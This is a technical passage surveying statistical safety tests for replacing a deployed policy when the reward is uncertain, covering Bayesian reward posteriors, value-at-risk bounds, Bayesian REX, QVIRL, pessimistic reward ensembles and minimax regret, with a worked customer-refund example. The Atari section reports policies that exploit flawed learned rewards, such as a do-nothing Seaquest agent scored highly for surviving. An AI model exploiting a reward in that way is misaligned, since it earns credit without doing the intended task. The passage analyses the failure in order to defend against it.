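*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) states a version of this problem for demonstrations. Given demonstrations D and a policy π, the aim is to compute a number ĝ(π, D) that satisfies

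Pr( g(π, R) ≥ ĝ(π, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where g can be any measure of how well π performs under the demonstrator's reward function R. If g is the value difference from the incumbent, ĝ is the lower bound that a safety test needs. The definition assumes that everything about the environment except the reward is known, which removes much of the estimation uncertainty.

Human judgements are harder to use than ordinary rewards. Gao, Gao and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* that these judgements are sparse and may depend on several underlying factors. For example, a patient might give a single rating after a month of treatment, based on pain, side effects and the manner of the staff. The rating alone wouldn't show which decisions had helped.

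*Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li et al., 2024) estimates a policy's value with *fitted-Q evaluation*. The procedure first predicts the reward for taking an action in a situation. It then fits a two-step prediction by adding the reward to the one-step prediction for the next situation, assuming the policy under evaluation chooses the next action. Further rounds extend the prediction to the whole episode. An error in the learned reward enters at every step, so a reward that is 0.01 too high at each step overstates the value of a 20-step episode by 0.2.

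Li et al. use a neural network for these predictions. A situation described by thousands of numbers may really vary in only a few ways, and they prove that a network of the right size then needs much less data than the thousands of numbers would suggest. If the reward is also smooth enough, meaning that similar situations have similar rewards, the results come close to those for directly observable rewards. Li et al. believe this was the first proof that off-policy evaluation from human feedback can be efficient. The proof establishes how quickly the error shrinks as data accumulate, but a safety test also requires a lower bound that the user can compute from the data at hand.

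Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, ask whether feedback on one model's responses can be used to evaluate another model, which would avoid the need to collect new feedback. They propose model-based and model-free estimators. In off-policy evaluation, a model-based estimator usually fits a reward model and applies it to the new policy's responses, while a model-free one usually reweights the logged feedback. Reweighting avoids relying on a reward model where it has little data, but large importance weights add noise to the estimate.

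A short calculation shows how errors in a learned reward interact with the mismatch between two policies. For a single decision, let p₀(a) and p₁(a) be the probabilities that the incumbent and the candidate take action a, and let e(a) be the learned reward minus the true one. Take E as the typical size of the error on the incumbent's own actions, so that E² = Σ p₀(a) e(a)². The error changes the candidate's estimated value by Σ p₁(a) e(a), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, gives

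|Σ p₁(a) e(a)| ≤ E × √(Σ p₁(a)² / p₀(a))

The square root is 1 when the policies are identical and grows as they diverge. For the value difference, p₁(a) − p₀(a) replaces p₁(a), so the square root grows from 0 instead of 1. In the earlier refund example, the incumbent gives refunds to 20% of dissatisfied customers.

| Candidate's refund rate | Factor for the candidate's value | Factor for the value difference |
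|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 2.24 | 2.00 |

If E is 0.1, the learned reward can distort the value difference by at most 0.05 for a candidate that gives refunds 40% of the time, but by up to 0.20 for one that always gives them. This error adds to the sampling error in the off-policy estimate, which also grows as the policies diverge. If the lower bound on the value difference under the learned reward is 0.06, the 40% candidate still passes, because the bound stays above zero after we subtract 0.05. The candidate that always gives refunds would need a lower bound above 0.20.

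The company can't calculate E without the true reward, so it needs an upper limit on E from the theory of reward learning. A tighter limit means a smaller deduction and fewer refusals. Chen et al. (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claim to improve on earlier limits. They also propose an offline algorithm that restricts the reward model's parameters to a range the dataset supports, and an online one that chooses which data to collect next.

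In *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) try to identify the best policy directly from noisy choices between pairs of trajectories, because learned reward models can be wrong and policies can exploit their errors. One intended use is multi-turn conversations. A company could use a method like this to find a candidate policy, but it would still need a separate test against the incumbent.

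## Tests that use a probability distribution over rewards

The combined test treats every reward function in the plausible set alike. If λ = 3 only just stays in the set, it can block a candidate as firmly as the most likely value can. A *Bayesian* test instead gives each reward function a probability. It starts from a *prior*, which describes how likely each function seemed before the evidence came in, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

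P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) × P(r)

Here P(r) is the prior, P(D | r) is the likelihood of the evidence, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The updated distribution is the *posterior*. The test accepts the candidate if

Pr( Δ(R) > 0 | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the company considers only λ = 1, 2 and 3, and at first thinks them equally likely. Suppose also that its evidence about customers is seven times as probable at λ = 1 as at λ = 3, and twice as probable at λ = 2 as at λ = 3. The posterior probabilities are then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the company has no strong prior opinion about the policies' resolution and error rates, the value difference at each λ is roughly normal around the trial's estimate.

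| λ | Posterior probability | Estimated difference | Standard error | Chance of no improvement | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | +0.06 | 0.022 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.02 | 0.028 | 24% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.036 | 71% | 7.1% |

The total chance of no improvement is about 12%, so the company rejects the candidate at δ = 0.05. A trial four times as large with the same estimates would lower that chance only to about 10%.

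If the company averaged the reward functions before testing the candidate, it would underestimate the risk, because the average leaves out the spread of λ. At the mean λ of 1.4, the estimated difference is 0.044 with a standard error of 0.0244, so the chance of no improvement appears to be about 3.6% and the candidate passes. With the spread included, the chance is 12%, and more than half of that comes from λ = 3. The mean reward still gives the correct expected gain, since the value difference is linear in λ.

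The answer also depends on the prior. If the company had started with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the chance of no improvement given the same evidence would have been about 2%, and the candidate would have passed. If it had started with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the chance would have been about 20%.

### Credible and confidence guarantees

A posterior probability gives a *credible* guarantee rather than the confidence guarantee of the earlier tests. Those tests limit false passes for each fixed R, over repeated datasets. The Bayesian test takes the data as given and averages over the reward functions that might be true. It therefore gives the probability that a candidate that has just passed is an improvement, which the error budget does not provide.

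The test's result is only as reliable as the prior. If the true values of λ across many companies follow the prior, at most a fraction δ of the companies that accept a candidate end up with a worse policy. But these errors may all occur at companies with an unusual λ, where the false-pass rate can be 100%.

The staff records are an example of this. They narrow λ to between 0.5 and 3, but every value in that range explains them equally well, so the posterior has the same shape as the prior within the range. With a uniform prior, the probability that λ is above the break-even point of 2.5 is 20%. With an exponential prior that has a mean of 0.8 before truncation to the range, it is 4%. If the trial's estimates are exactly right, a company with the second prior accepts the candidate at δ = 0.05. It will do so every time even if its true λ is 3, however many years of staff records it collects.

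Economists have met the same difficulty in models of how people make a series of choices. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) cites Moon and Schorfheide's 2012 result that when the data can only narrow a quantity to a range, Bayesian credible sets are too small to have the coverage of a confidence set. With the uniform prior, for example, a 95% credible interval could run from 0.5 to 2.875, and it would miss a true λ of 2.9 in every repetition.

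*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to put the prior on quantities that the data can determine. For the company, these are the staff's resolution and error rates at each pace. Each posterior draw of these rates implies an interval for λ, and the company keeps a range that contains the entire interval in 95% of draws. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) finds that, under its conditions, ordinary credible sets also have correct coverage if they use a flat prior and keep the values with the highest likelihood. Such sets include either all or none of the values that explain the data equally well.

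Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote on whether an action is dangerous gives the wrong answer if that member is outvoted, whereas the most pessimistic member's estimate can't understate the danger. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the paper uses the posterior to limit how much a pessimistic theory counts.

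One of their results also turns a posterior into a plausible set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. The reasoning for rewards is short. Bayes' rule gives

P(R) / P(R | D) = Σ P(r) × P(D | r) / P(D | R)

where the sum covers every reward function r. Averaged over the datasets that R could produce, each ratio P(D | r) / P(D | R) is at most 1, so the whole sum averages at most 1. A positive quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.

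The company can therefore keep every reward function whose posterior probability is at least δ_R times its prior probability, and use these functions in the combined test. With equal priors and δ_R = 0.025, the cutoff is about 0.008. All three values of λ meet this cutoff, and the candidate fails. It also fails with either of the unequal priors above, although it passed the posterior test with one of them.

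This method requires only that the prior give R a nonzero probability. The posterior test requires the prior to assign roughly the right relative probabilities to the possible reward functions, while a confidence set requires no prior.

A Bayesian test makes a stronger assumption, but it doesn't need separate data for the search. If the prior is right, the posterior is right whichever candidate the search picks. But the prior must also describe how good candidates tend to be. A company that searches a hundred candidates with a flat prior on each one's rates will overestimate how good the selected candidate is.

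### Brown and Niekum's bound

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a posterior over rewards to judge policies from a handful of demonstrations. They built on *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007. It assumes that a demonstrator in situation s usually picks a good action, with likelihood

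P(D | r) = Π e^(cQ(s,a)) / Σ e^(cQ(s,b))

The product is over the demonstrated choices, and the sum is over every available action b. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, if r is the true reward. The number c describes how reliable the demonstrator is. If one of two actions is worth 0.1 more than the other, the demonstrator picks it 73% of the time when c is 10 and over 99% of the time when c is 50.

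The posterior rarely has a formula, so the algorithm draws samples from it by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a random walk over the reward weights that spends more time where the posterior is higher. At each step the algorithm must compute the optimal behaviour under the proposed reward, which makes the method slow.

Brown and Niekum measure a policy's loss under each sampled reward:

loss(π, r) = V*(r) − V(π, r)

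where V*(r) is the value of the best possible policy under r. They fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. They then bound a high quantile of the losses, which people in finance call the *value at risk*. At α = 0.95, this is the level that the loss stays at or below with 95% posterior probability. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
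2. Compute the policy's loss under each one.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss in position k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉.

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645, so with 1,000 samples and α = 0.95 the algorithm reports the 961st loss instead of the 950th. The extra 11 positions allow for the limited number of samples, and a longer run makes this allowance negligible. The 95% confidence applies only to the computation. The error probability that a safety test allows corresponds to 1 − α.

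The formula for k uses a normal approximation and treats the samples as independent. Successive steps of a random walk are not independent, so Brown and Niekum keep only one of every few samples. In a companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), they show that the error of the normal approximation is at most 0.7655/√(Nα(1 − α)). With 1,000 samples this bound is 11%, more than the 5% the formula is meant to control, although the actual error is probably far smaller. Later work uses the exact binomial distribution.

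The bound was tested in 200 random grid worlds, where a robot had to infer the penalties for different terrains. The table compares the bound with an older one by Syed and Schapire that uses a Hoeffding-type inequality.

| Demonstrations | Bound on the 0.95 value at risk | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. In these worlds a policy can lose at most 1 per step, or 10 in total after discounting, so all three of the older bound's figures are useless. The new bound was at or above the true loss 98% of the time.

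That 98% offers limited reassurance because the experimenters drew the true rewards at random from a uniform distribution and gave the algorithm a uniform prior, which made the prior correct by construction. A correct posterior has to perform well on average in such a test. Syed and Schapire's bound, by contrast, holds for any fixed reward of the assumed form, which is partly why it is so loose.

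The bound also failed when the likelihood was wrong. In another experiment, the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. The bounds were still accurate with c between 1 and 10, but they were often too low with c = 50 because the algorithm treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate choices.

In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies using a single demonstration of 100 steps. The demonstrator changed lanes at random but never hit another car.

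| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | Value-at-risk bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The value-at-risk bound ranked the policies correctly, while the worst-case bound ranked the safest one last. The worst-case bound compares only how often each feature occurs, and it allows any weights of the required total size, including weights that make the right lane terrible. A set limited to weights that are plausible given the demonstration would have excluded some of these, so the result is evidence against ignoring likelihood more than against worst-case tests in general.

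### Replacing the optimal policy with the incumbent

A candidate policy with a small loss compared with the best possible policy may still be worse than the incumbent, whose loss may be even smaller, but a candidate far from optimal may beat a poor incumbent under every reward function.

*Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* defines a new policy as an improvement over a baseline if its value at risk is no higher than the baseline's. This compares two quantiles, which can come from different reward functions. In the invented example, suppose there is no sampling error and the candidate and the incumbent are the only policies available. The incumbent's loss is 0.06 at λ = 1, 0.02 at λ = 2 and zero at λ = 3. The candidate's loss is zero at λ = 1 and λ = 2, and 0.02 at λ = 3. If these values of λ have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the 0.95 value at risk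 is 0.06 for the incumbent and 0.02 for the candidate. The candidate therefore counts as an improvement, even though it has a 10% chance of being worse than the incumbent.

For a safety test, the company would replace the loss in step 2 with the value difference Δ(r) under the same sampled reward, and check a low quantile instead of a high one. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, it would accept the candidate if the 40th smallest difference is above zero. To include estimation uncertainty, the company would also draw the policies' rates from their posterior each time it draws λ. In the invented example, the candidate would fail because about 122 of the 1,000 differences would be at or below zero, and the test allows at most 39.

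In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) tested a robot that stops asking for demonstrations when a lower quantile of its percentage improvement over a baseline policy passes a chosen threshold. They measured the accuracy of its stopping decisions with an F1 score, which falls below 1 when the robot stops too early or fails to stop when it could. The scores were between 0.95 and 1.00 in four simulated tasks with thresholds of 20% to 60%.

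Their formula divides the value difference by the baseline's value, which is unsafe when that value can be negative. At λ = 9, the invented incumbent is worth −0.40 and the candidate −0.66. The formula gives (−0.26)/(−0.40), a 65% improvement for a policy that is worse. Using the plain difference avoids this problem.

Trinh and colleagues also tested how demonstrators' mistakes affect their main stopping rule, which compares the robot with the optimal policy. The robot stopped too early less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. When 11 people gave the demonstrations, 14% were suboptimal in one task and 8% in another, so the method seems to tolerate some ordinary human error in simple tasks.

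### Do-nothing policies in Atari games

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning was too slow for video games because finding the optimal behaviour for one proposed reward could take ten hours. In 2020, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* introduced Bayesian REX, which avoids this step by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the total rewards of ranked demonstrations.

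A neural network learns to summarise the screen in 64 features. The algorithm then freezes the network and samples only the 64 weights that turn these features into a reward. A policy's value is the weighted sum of its average feature totals, so a few test games are enough to evaluate the policy under every sampled reward. With 12 demonstrations, which make 66 pairs, a laptop could sample 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes.

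The researchers used the fifth percentile of a policy's value as its lower bound. They computed it for four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the real score, and for a fifth policy that did nothing. They also tested a policy trained on the single most probable reward function. The predicted values below are in units of the learned reward, not game points.

| Game and policy | Mean predicted value | Fifth percentile | Real score | Steps per game |
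|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, policy A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 203 |
| Breakout, policy D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1,021 |
| Breakout, never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 | 8,780 |
| Beam Rider, policy D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |
| Seaquest, policy D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 | 2,265 |
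| Seaquest, does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 | 99,994 |

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break bricks. A policy that never releases the ball had three times the mean predicted value of policy D but a much lower fifth percentile. The fifth percentile therefore revealed the problem, as it did even more clearly in Beam Rider. However, this policy's fifth percentile of 1.0 was still above policy A's 0.5, even though A scores some points. The fifth percentile was also far too low for the best policy in the table, because some sampled rewards heavily penalised that policy for breaking layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached.

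The lower quantile failed in Seaquest, where a policy that did nothing scored no points but had a lower bound more than 30 times policy D's. Policy D earned about 0.0246 of predicted reward per step and the do-nothing policy about 0.0247, which suggests that the learned reward mostly counted time steps. Better players in the demonstrations had probably lasted longer, so a reward for survival explained the rankings well, and the do-nothing policy survived until the emulator timed out.

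The posterior covers only different weightings of the same 64 features. If nearly all the weightings that fit the rankings reward survival, the samples will share that error, as separately trained reward models can, and their agreement will look like certainty. A do-nothing candidate would almost certainly pass a test against policy D here, even if the test used the value difference.

Adding one ranked demonstration of doing nothing lowered the policy's fifth percentile to −578.2. The features therefore contained some information that distinguished playing from waiting, but it had little weight under the original rankings and prior. Someone had to suspect the flaw before they could supply the right demonstration. If the features contain no such information, as in a survey that mentions only wrong delivery dates, more rankings can't correct the posterior.

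Comparing lower bounds can fail even when episodes are the same length. In another Beam Rider test, each policy played 2,000 steps. A policy trained with Bayesian REX had a fifth percentile of 38.1 and scored 649 points, while one trained on the real score had a fifth percentile of 19.5 and scored 2,135 points. If the policy trained on the real score had been the incumbent, the comparison would have favoured replacing it with a much worse one.

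### Faster and larger posteriors

These experiments date from 2020 and earlier, and newer methods can estimate a posterior in larger problems. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce QVIRL, which fits a distribution over the Q-values instead of the rewards. Going from a reward to its Q-values means solving the whole decision problem, but the reverse takes one step:

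r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′. QVIRL also replaces MCMC with *variational inference*, which adjusts a simpler distribution until it approximates the posterior.

In 100 random grid worlds, Bajgar and colleagues checked how often 90% credible intervals for the reward in each state contained the true reward. The rate was 90% for QVIRL, 89% for a slow MCMC method used as a reference, and only 52% for AVRIL, a fast method from 2021. AVRIL ties its reward distribution to a single estimate of the Q-values, which leaves out much of the uncertainty. A safety test using AVRIL's intervals would have been badly overconfident, even though the method is nominally Bayesian.

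QVIRL was less accurate about the worst cases, which matter most to a safety test. The researchers scored policies by their average value in the worst 10% of the reference posterior, on a scale where 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. QVIRL's cautious policy scored 49.7, its ordinary policy 49.0, and the reference method's cautious policy 62.1. The policy that was optimal under the true reward scored −4.1 because it crossed states that no demonstration had covered. A test based on this posterior could therefore reject the best available policy, as the Breakout result also suggests.

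QVIRL can also learn from raw game images. In Pong and Space Invaders, it played about as well as a leading method that does not estimate uncertainty over rewards. The experiments measured how well it played and how well it predicted an expert's moves, but not whether lower bounds on value were correct, so it is unclear whether QVIRL would have detected the do-nothing policy in Seaquest.

For language models, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a posterior over reward functions from Bradley–Terry comparisons, checks it with diagnostics for uncertainty, and then tests whether the inferred reward is useful for training a policy. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) fits a normal distribution around the best estimate of the roughly 512 parameters in a reward model's final layer, mainly to choose which questions to ask people. The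 language model underneath stays frozen. As in Bayesian REX, fitting a distribution over only the final layer takes little compute but leaves out any uncertainty about the features.

A Bayesian treatment of rewards is not always cautious, either. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) analyses a common formulation in which the probability that a response is "optimal" grows exponentially with its reward. Averaging that probability over an uncertain reward gives an effective reward of

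β log E[e^(r/β)]

where β sets how strongly training keeps the policy near its starting point. This is never below the mean reward, and for a normal distribution with variance σ² it exceeds the mean by σ²/(2β). With β = 0.5 and σ = 1, an uncertain response gets a bonus of 1. Training on this effective reward would push a candidate towards the responses about which the company knows least, making it more likely to fail a test that uses a lower quantile.

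## Reducing refusals: better candidates and better data

The main objection to requiring improvement under every plausible reward function is that the test refuses too many good candidates. When λ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3, the invented candidate passes in only about 0.6% of trials. If the true λ is 1, the company refuses a better policy more than 99% of the time. Each refusal then forgoes 0.06 per request, or 60,000 resolved requests for every million the assistant handles. The loss the test prevents is smaller, since at λ = 3 the candidate is worse by only 0.02 per request.

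A larger error budget or more staff records would not help much, because the candidate is worse at λ = 3 and the staff's choices do not rule out that value. The company can do better by proposing candidates that are more likely to pass, or by collecting evidence that settles the comparison. Neither approach weakens the guarantee, but both have drawbacks.

### Training that lowers uncertain rewards

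*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a pessimistic counterpart to the bonus for uncertain responses. The derivation imagines an adversary who can replace the distribution of a response's reward with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest total of average reward and payment that the adversary can reach is the response's effective reward:

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

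This is never above the mean reward. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β).

Developers already combine the scores of several reward models in three ways that fit this formula. A very large β gives the average score, a very small β gives the lowest score, and the normal case gives the average minus a multiple of the variance. If eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it −1, the average is 0.6.

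| β | Exact effective reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

In the last row, the variance formula gives a reward far below the lowest score from any model. The paper still recommends this formula for small groups of models, because a few scores reveal little about the rest of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. The argument is theoretical, with no experiments.

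In the invented example, this kind of training raises the penalty for a harmful error. The earlier posterior gives λ = 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the mean penalty is 1.4, but with β = 0.5 the exact formula gives about 2.0. The trained policy will make fewer errors, but it will still accept one in return for 2.5 extra resolutions, which is a loss at λ = 3. A penalty of 3 would rule out such trades, but it would also rule out all trades that gain between one and three resolutions per error, which are worthwhile if λ is really 1.

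Pessimistic training addresses reward uncertainty by lowering the reward of each response, but the test concerns a difference between policies. If a candidate makes fewer errors than the incumbent, its worst case is the lowest plausible error penalty λ, so raising the penalty exaggerates its advantage. Like Banerjee and Gopalan's risk-aware update, pessimistic training also cannot correct an error that all the reward models share.

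### Changing only the clear cases

A candidate can also fail because it changes too much. Suppose half of the company's requests are simple and half are complicated. On simple requests, the candidate's resolution rate is 12 percentage points higher than the incumbent's, and its rate of harmful errors is 1 point higher. On complicated requests, the increases are 8 and 7 points. Across all requests, they average to the original 10 and 4 points.

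A hybrid policy could use the candidate for simple requests and the incumbent for complicated ones. It would resolve 56% of requests and make a harmful error in 10.5%, compared with the incumbent's 50% and 10%, so its value difference would be 0.06 − 0.005λ.

| λ | Candidate's value difference | Hybrid's value difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.080 | +0.058 |
| 1 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| 3 | −0.020 | +0.045 |

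The hybrid is better than the incumbent at every plausible λ, and more trial data can now lead to a pass. If a new trial of the original size gave these estimates, the lowest bound would be −0.005 and the hybrid would narrowly fail. With twice as many requests, the bound would be 0.010 and the hybrid would pass. The calculation for the larger trial divides the original standard errors, 0.02 for resolutions and 0.01 for harmful errors, by √2. Complicated requests add no noise because the incumbent handles them under both policies. The drawback of the hybrid is a smaller gain if λ is low.

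*Policy Learning with Abstention* gives a method for identifying the clear cases when deciding whether to treat someone. The algorithm uses half of its search data to find the policy with the highest estimated value, along with every policy whose estimate is too close to rule out. It then modifies each of these policies to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one, and uses the other half of the data to choose among the modified policies. In this comparison, abstaining is scored as the average of the results of treating and not treating, plus a small bonus, so a larger bonus encourages more abstention.

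In a safety test, the baseline policy decides wherever the new policy abstains. In the simulations, the algorithm tried five bonuses from 0 to 0.20, starting with the smallest, and tested each resulting policy on separate data. Each test had an error limit of 0.05/5 = 0.01, and the algorithm returned the first policy to pass.

The simulations also included high-confidence policy improvement and a simpler method that tested only the policy with the highest estimated value. With 500 observations or fewer, the simpler method did better, perhaps because it needed no correction for five tests. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method improved on the baseline most often and by the largest average amount.

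This method addresses only estimation uncertainty, because the data record a reward for every outcome. When scoring abstention, it compares abstaining with a random choice, although the baseline that takes over may be much better or worse than random. The search may therefore abstain too often or too rarely, but the final test still limits false passes. A similar method could handle reward uncertainty by deferring to the incumbent wherever plausible reward functions disagree, as they do on the complicated requests.

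### Choosing how far to move

The best-of-N method provides a ready-made range of candidates, from N = 1, which is the incumbent, to large values of N, which follow the automatic scorer closely. Schweisthal and colleagues measured how much is lost by choosing the N with the highest lower bound on improvement instead of the one with the highest estimate. They used 3,973 logged answers to mathematics problems and repeated each experiment 100 times, with N up to 256.

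They estimated accuracy in two ways. One reweights the logged results. The other, called doubly robust, uses the reweighted data to correct predicted results. Each cell gives the average gain in accuracy over N = 1, in percentage points, and how often the chosen N was worse than N = 1.

| Model, scorer and estimator | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST, reweighted | −0.84, 77% | 0.00, 1% |
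| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST, doubly robust | −0.82, 73% | −0.19, 14% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork, reweighted | +2.57, 0% | +0.38, 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork, doubly robust | +2.91, 0% | +2.23, 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork, reweighted | +21.86, 0% | +16.17, 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork, doubly robust | +22.91, 0% | +20.57, 0% |

With the OASST scorer, N = 1 was the best choice for Qwen, and the lower bound prevented most of the harmful changes. With the more reliable Skywork scorer, no changes were harmful, so the lower bound only reduced the gains. The doubly robust estimator kept more of those gains because its intervals were narrower, but they were sometimes too narrow. For Qwen with the OASST scorer, its 95% intervals at N = 256 contained the true accuracy only 85% of the time.

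A harm rate of 14% would exceed a 5% error limit. At N = 256, the reweighted data was about as informative as 25 ordinary observations, too few for a large-sample guarantee to be reliable. Extending the range to N = 512 raised the harm rate from 14% to 33%. A company that wants to keep the guarantee should exclude the candidates with the largest N before it starts testing.

The method addresses estimation uncertainty. It can detect a misleading scorer, but only because the logs record whether each answer was correct. Schweisthal and colleagues also describe a version for preferences, which estimates how often a best-of-N response is preferred to an ordinary one. As in the HC-RLHF experiments, a policy's responses could be preferred more often even though the policy has a lower value.

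*Conformal Policy Control* provides a continuous range between a safe policy and an optimised one by limiting how much more likely any response can become. With a cap b, the new probability of response y is proportional to

min( π₁(y), b × π₀(y) )

In the earlier refund example, the incumbent refunds 20% of dissatisfied customers and the candidate refunds 40%. A cap of 2 or more leaves the candidate unchanged. A cap of 1.5 lowers its refund rate to 33%, a cap of 1 lowers it to 25%, and a cap of 0.75 makes the candidate identical to the incumbent.

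The user sets a limit α on the average loss, such as the rate of harmful errors. Starting with the smallest cap, the algorithm estimates the loss by reweighting data from the safe policy, then adds an allowance for the next, unseen case, assuming it has the largest possible loss. The algorithm raises the cap step by step and stops before the total exceeds α.

Unlike a safety test, the method limits the average loss over possible datasets, and this average can exceed the limit by a small amount that depends on how much one observation can change the chosen cap. If the method produced a policy with a 5% error rate in half of all repetitions and a 19% rate in the other half, the 12% average would meet a 12% limit even though the policy exceeded it half the time. The method also requires a safe policy that is already within the limit, a stable mix of requests and known response probabilities.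 The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

In one of those experiments, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem resembling the design of biological molecules. Without a limit on violations, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's constraints. The method restrained violations, and limits above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. In three data-selection tasks, the method kept violations to the chosen 20% while prediction errors fell.

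These results concern uncertainty in estimating a loss that the experimenters could observe. Staying closer to the incumbent does not by itself deal with reward uncertainty. Suppose the company sends a random half of its requests to the invented candidate and the rest to the incumbent. The value difference halves at every λ, so at λ = 3 it is −0.01 instead of −0.02. That is still a loss, so the test still refuses. A cap helps only if it mainly reduces the responses whose value is uncertain, as the hybrid policy does for complicated requests.

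### Minimax regret and what to ask

The hybrid gives up some improvement because the company doesn't know λ, and finding out may be cheaper. Regret helps to show which facts about the reward are worth paying for. If V*(r) is the value of the best available policy under r, a *minimax regret* policy achieves

min over π of max over plausible r of [V*(r) − V(π, r)]

Suppose the incumbent and the original candidate are the only policies available, and there is no sampling error. Keeping the incumbent has a maximum regret of 0.08 per request, which occurs if λ is 0.5. Switching to the candidate has a maximum regret of 0.02, which occurs if λ is 3. The candidate is therefore the minimax-regret choice. If the company can randomise, sending 80% of requests to the candidate reduces the maximum regret to 0.016.

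Deciding by minimax regret would avoid this refusal but abandon the guarantee. If λ is 3, the company would replace the incumbent with a worse policy every time. Someone who cares equally about losses from changing policies and losses from keeping the incumbent may accept that, but a safety test is for people who want stronger protection against making things worse.

Regret can guide the collection of evidence without weakening the test. Regan and Boutilier start with lower and upper limits on each unknown reward, then ask questions such as "is this reward at least b?". Their algorithm finds the minimax regret policy and the rival policy that could outperform it by the most. It multiplies the width of each reward's interval by how often either policy would collect that reward. The next question is about the midpoint of the interval with the largest product. The algorithm skips rewards that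 neither policy collects, because they can't affect the regret.

In tests on 20 random decision problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method needed fewer than 100 questions on average to reduce the largest possible regret to zero, which proves that a policy is optimal. The total width of the intervals was still 67.8% of its starting value. Always halving the widest interval instead reduced the total width to 15.6% but lowered the regret more slowly. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 unknown rewards.

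The simulated users in these tests never made mistakes, and the transitions were known. To use the method for a safety test, a company would weight each interval by the difference between how often the candidate and the incumbent collect that reward. If both policies collect a reward equally often, it cancels out, so the company has no reason to ask about it.

A company can sometimes prepare more than one policy and choose between them once the uncertainty is resolved. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies problems where this happens shortly before deployment. For example, a rescue team might learn which roads are blocked only on arrival. Finding even one minimax regret policy is NP-hard in this setting. On every benchmark, adding a second policy brought the largest reduction in regret, often to nearly zero. In the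 invented example, the incumbent and the candidate are enough for zero regret if the company can find out whether λ is above or below 2.5.

### Demonstrations that reveal regret

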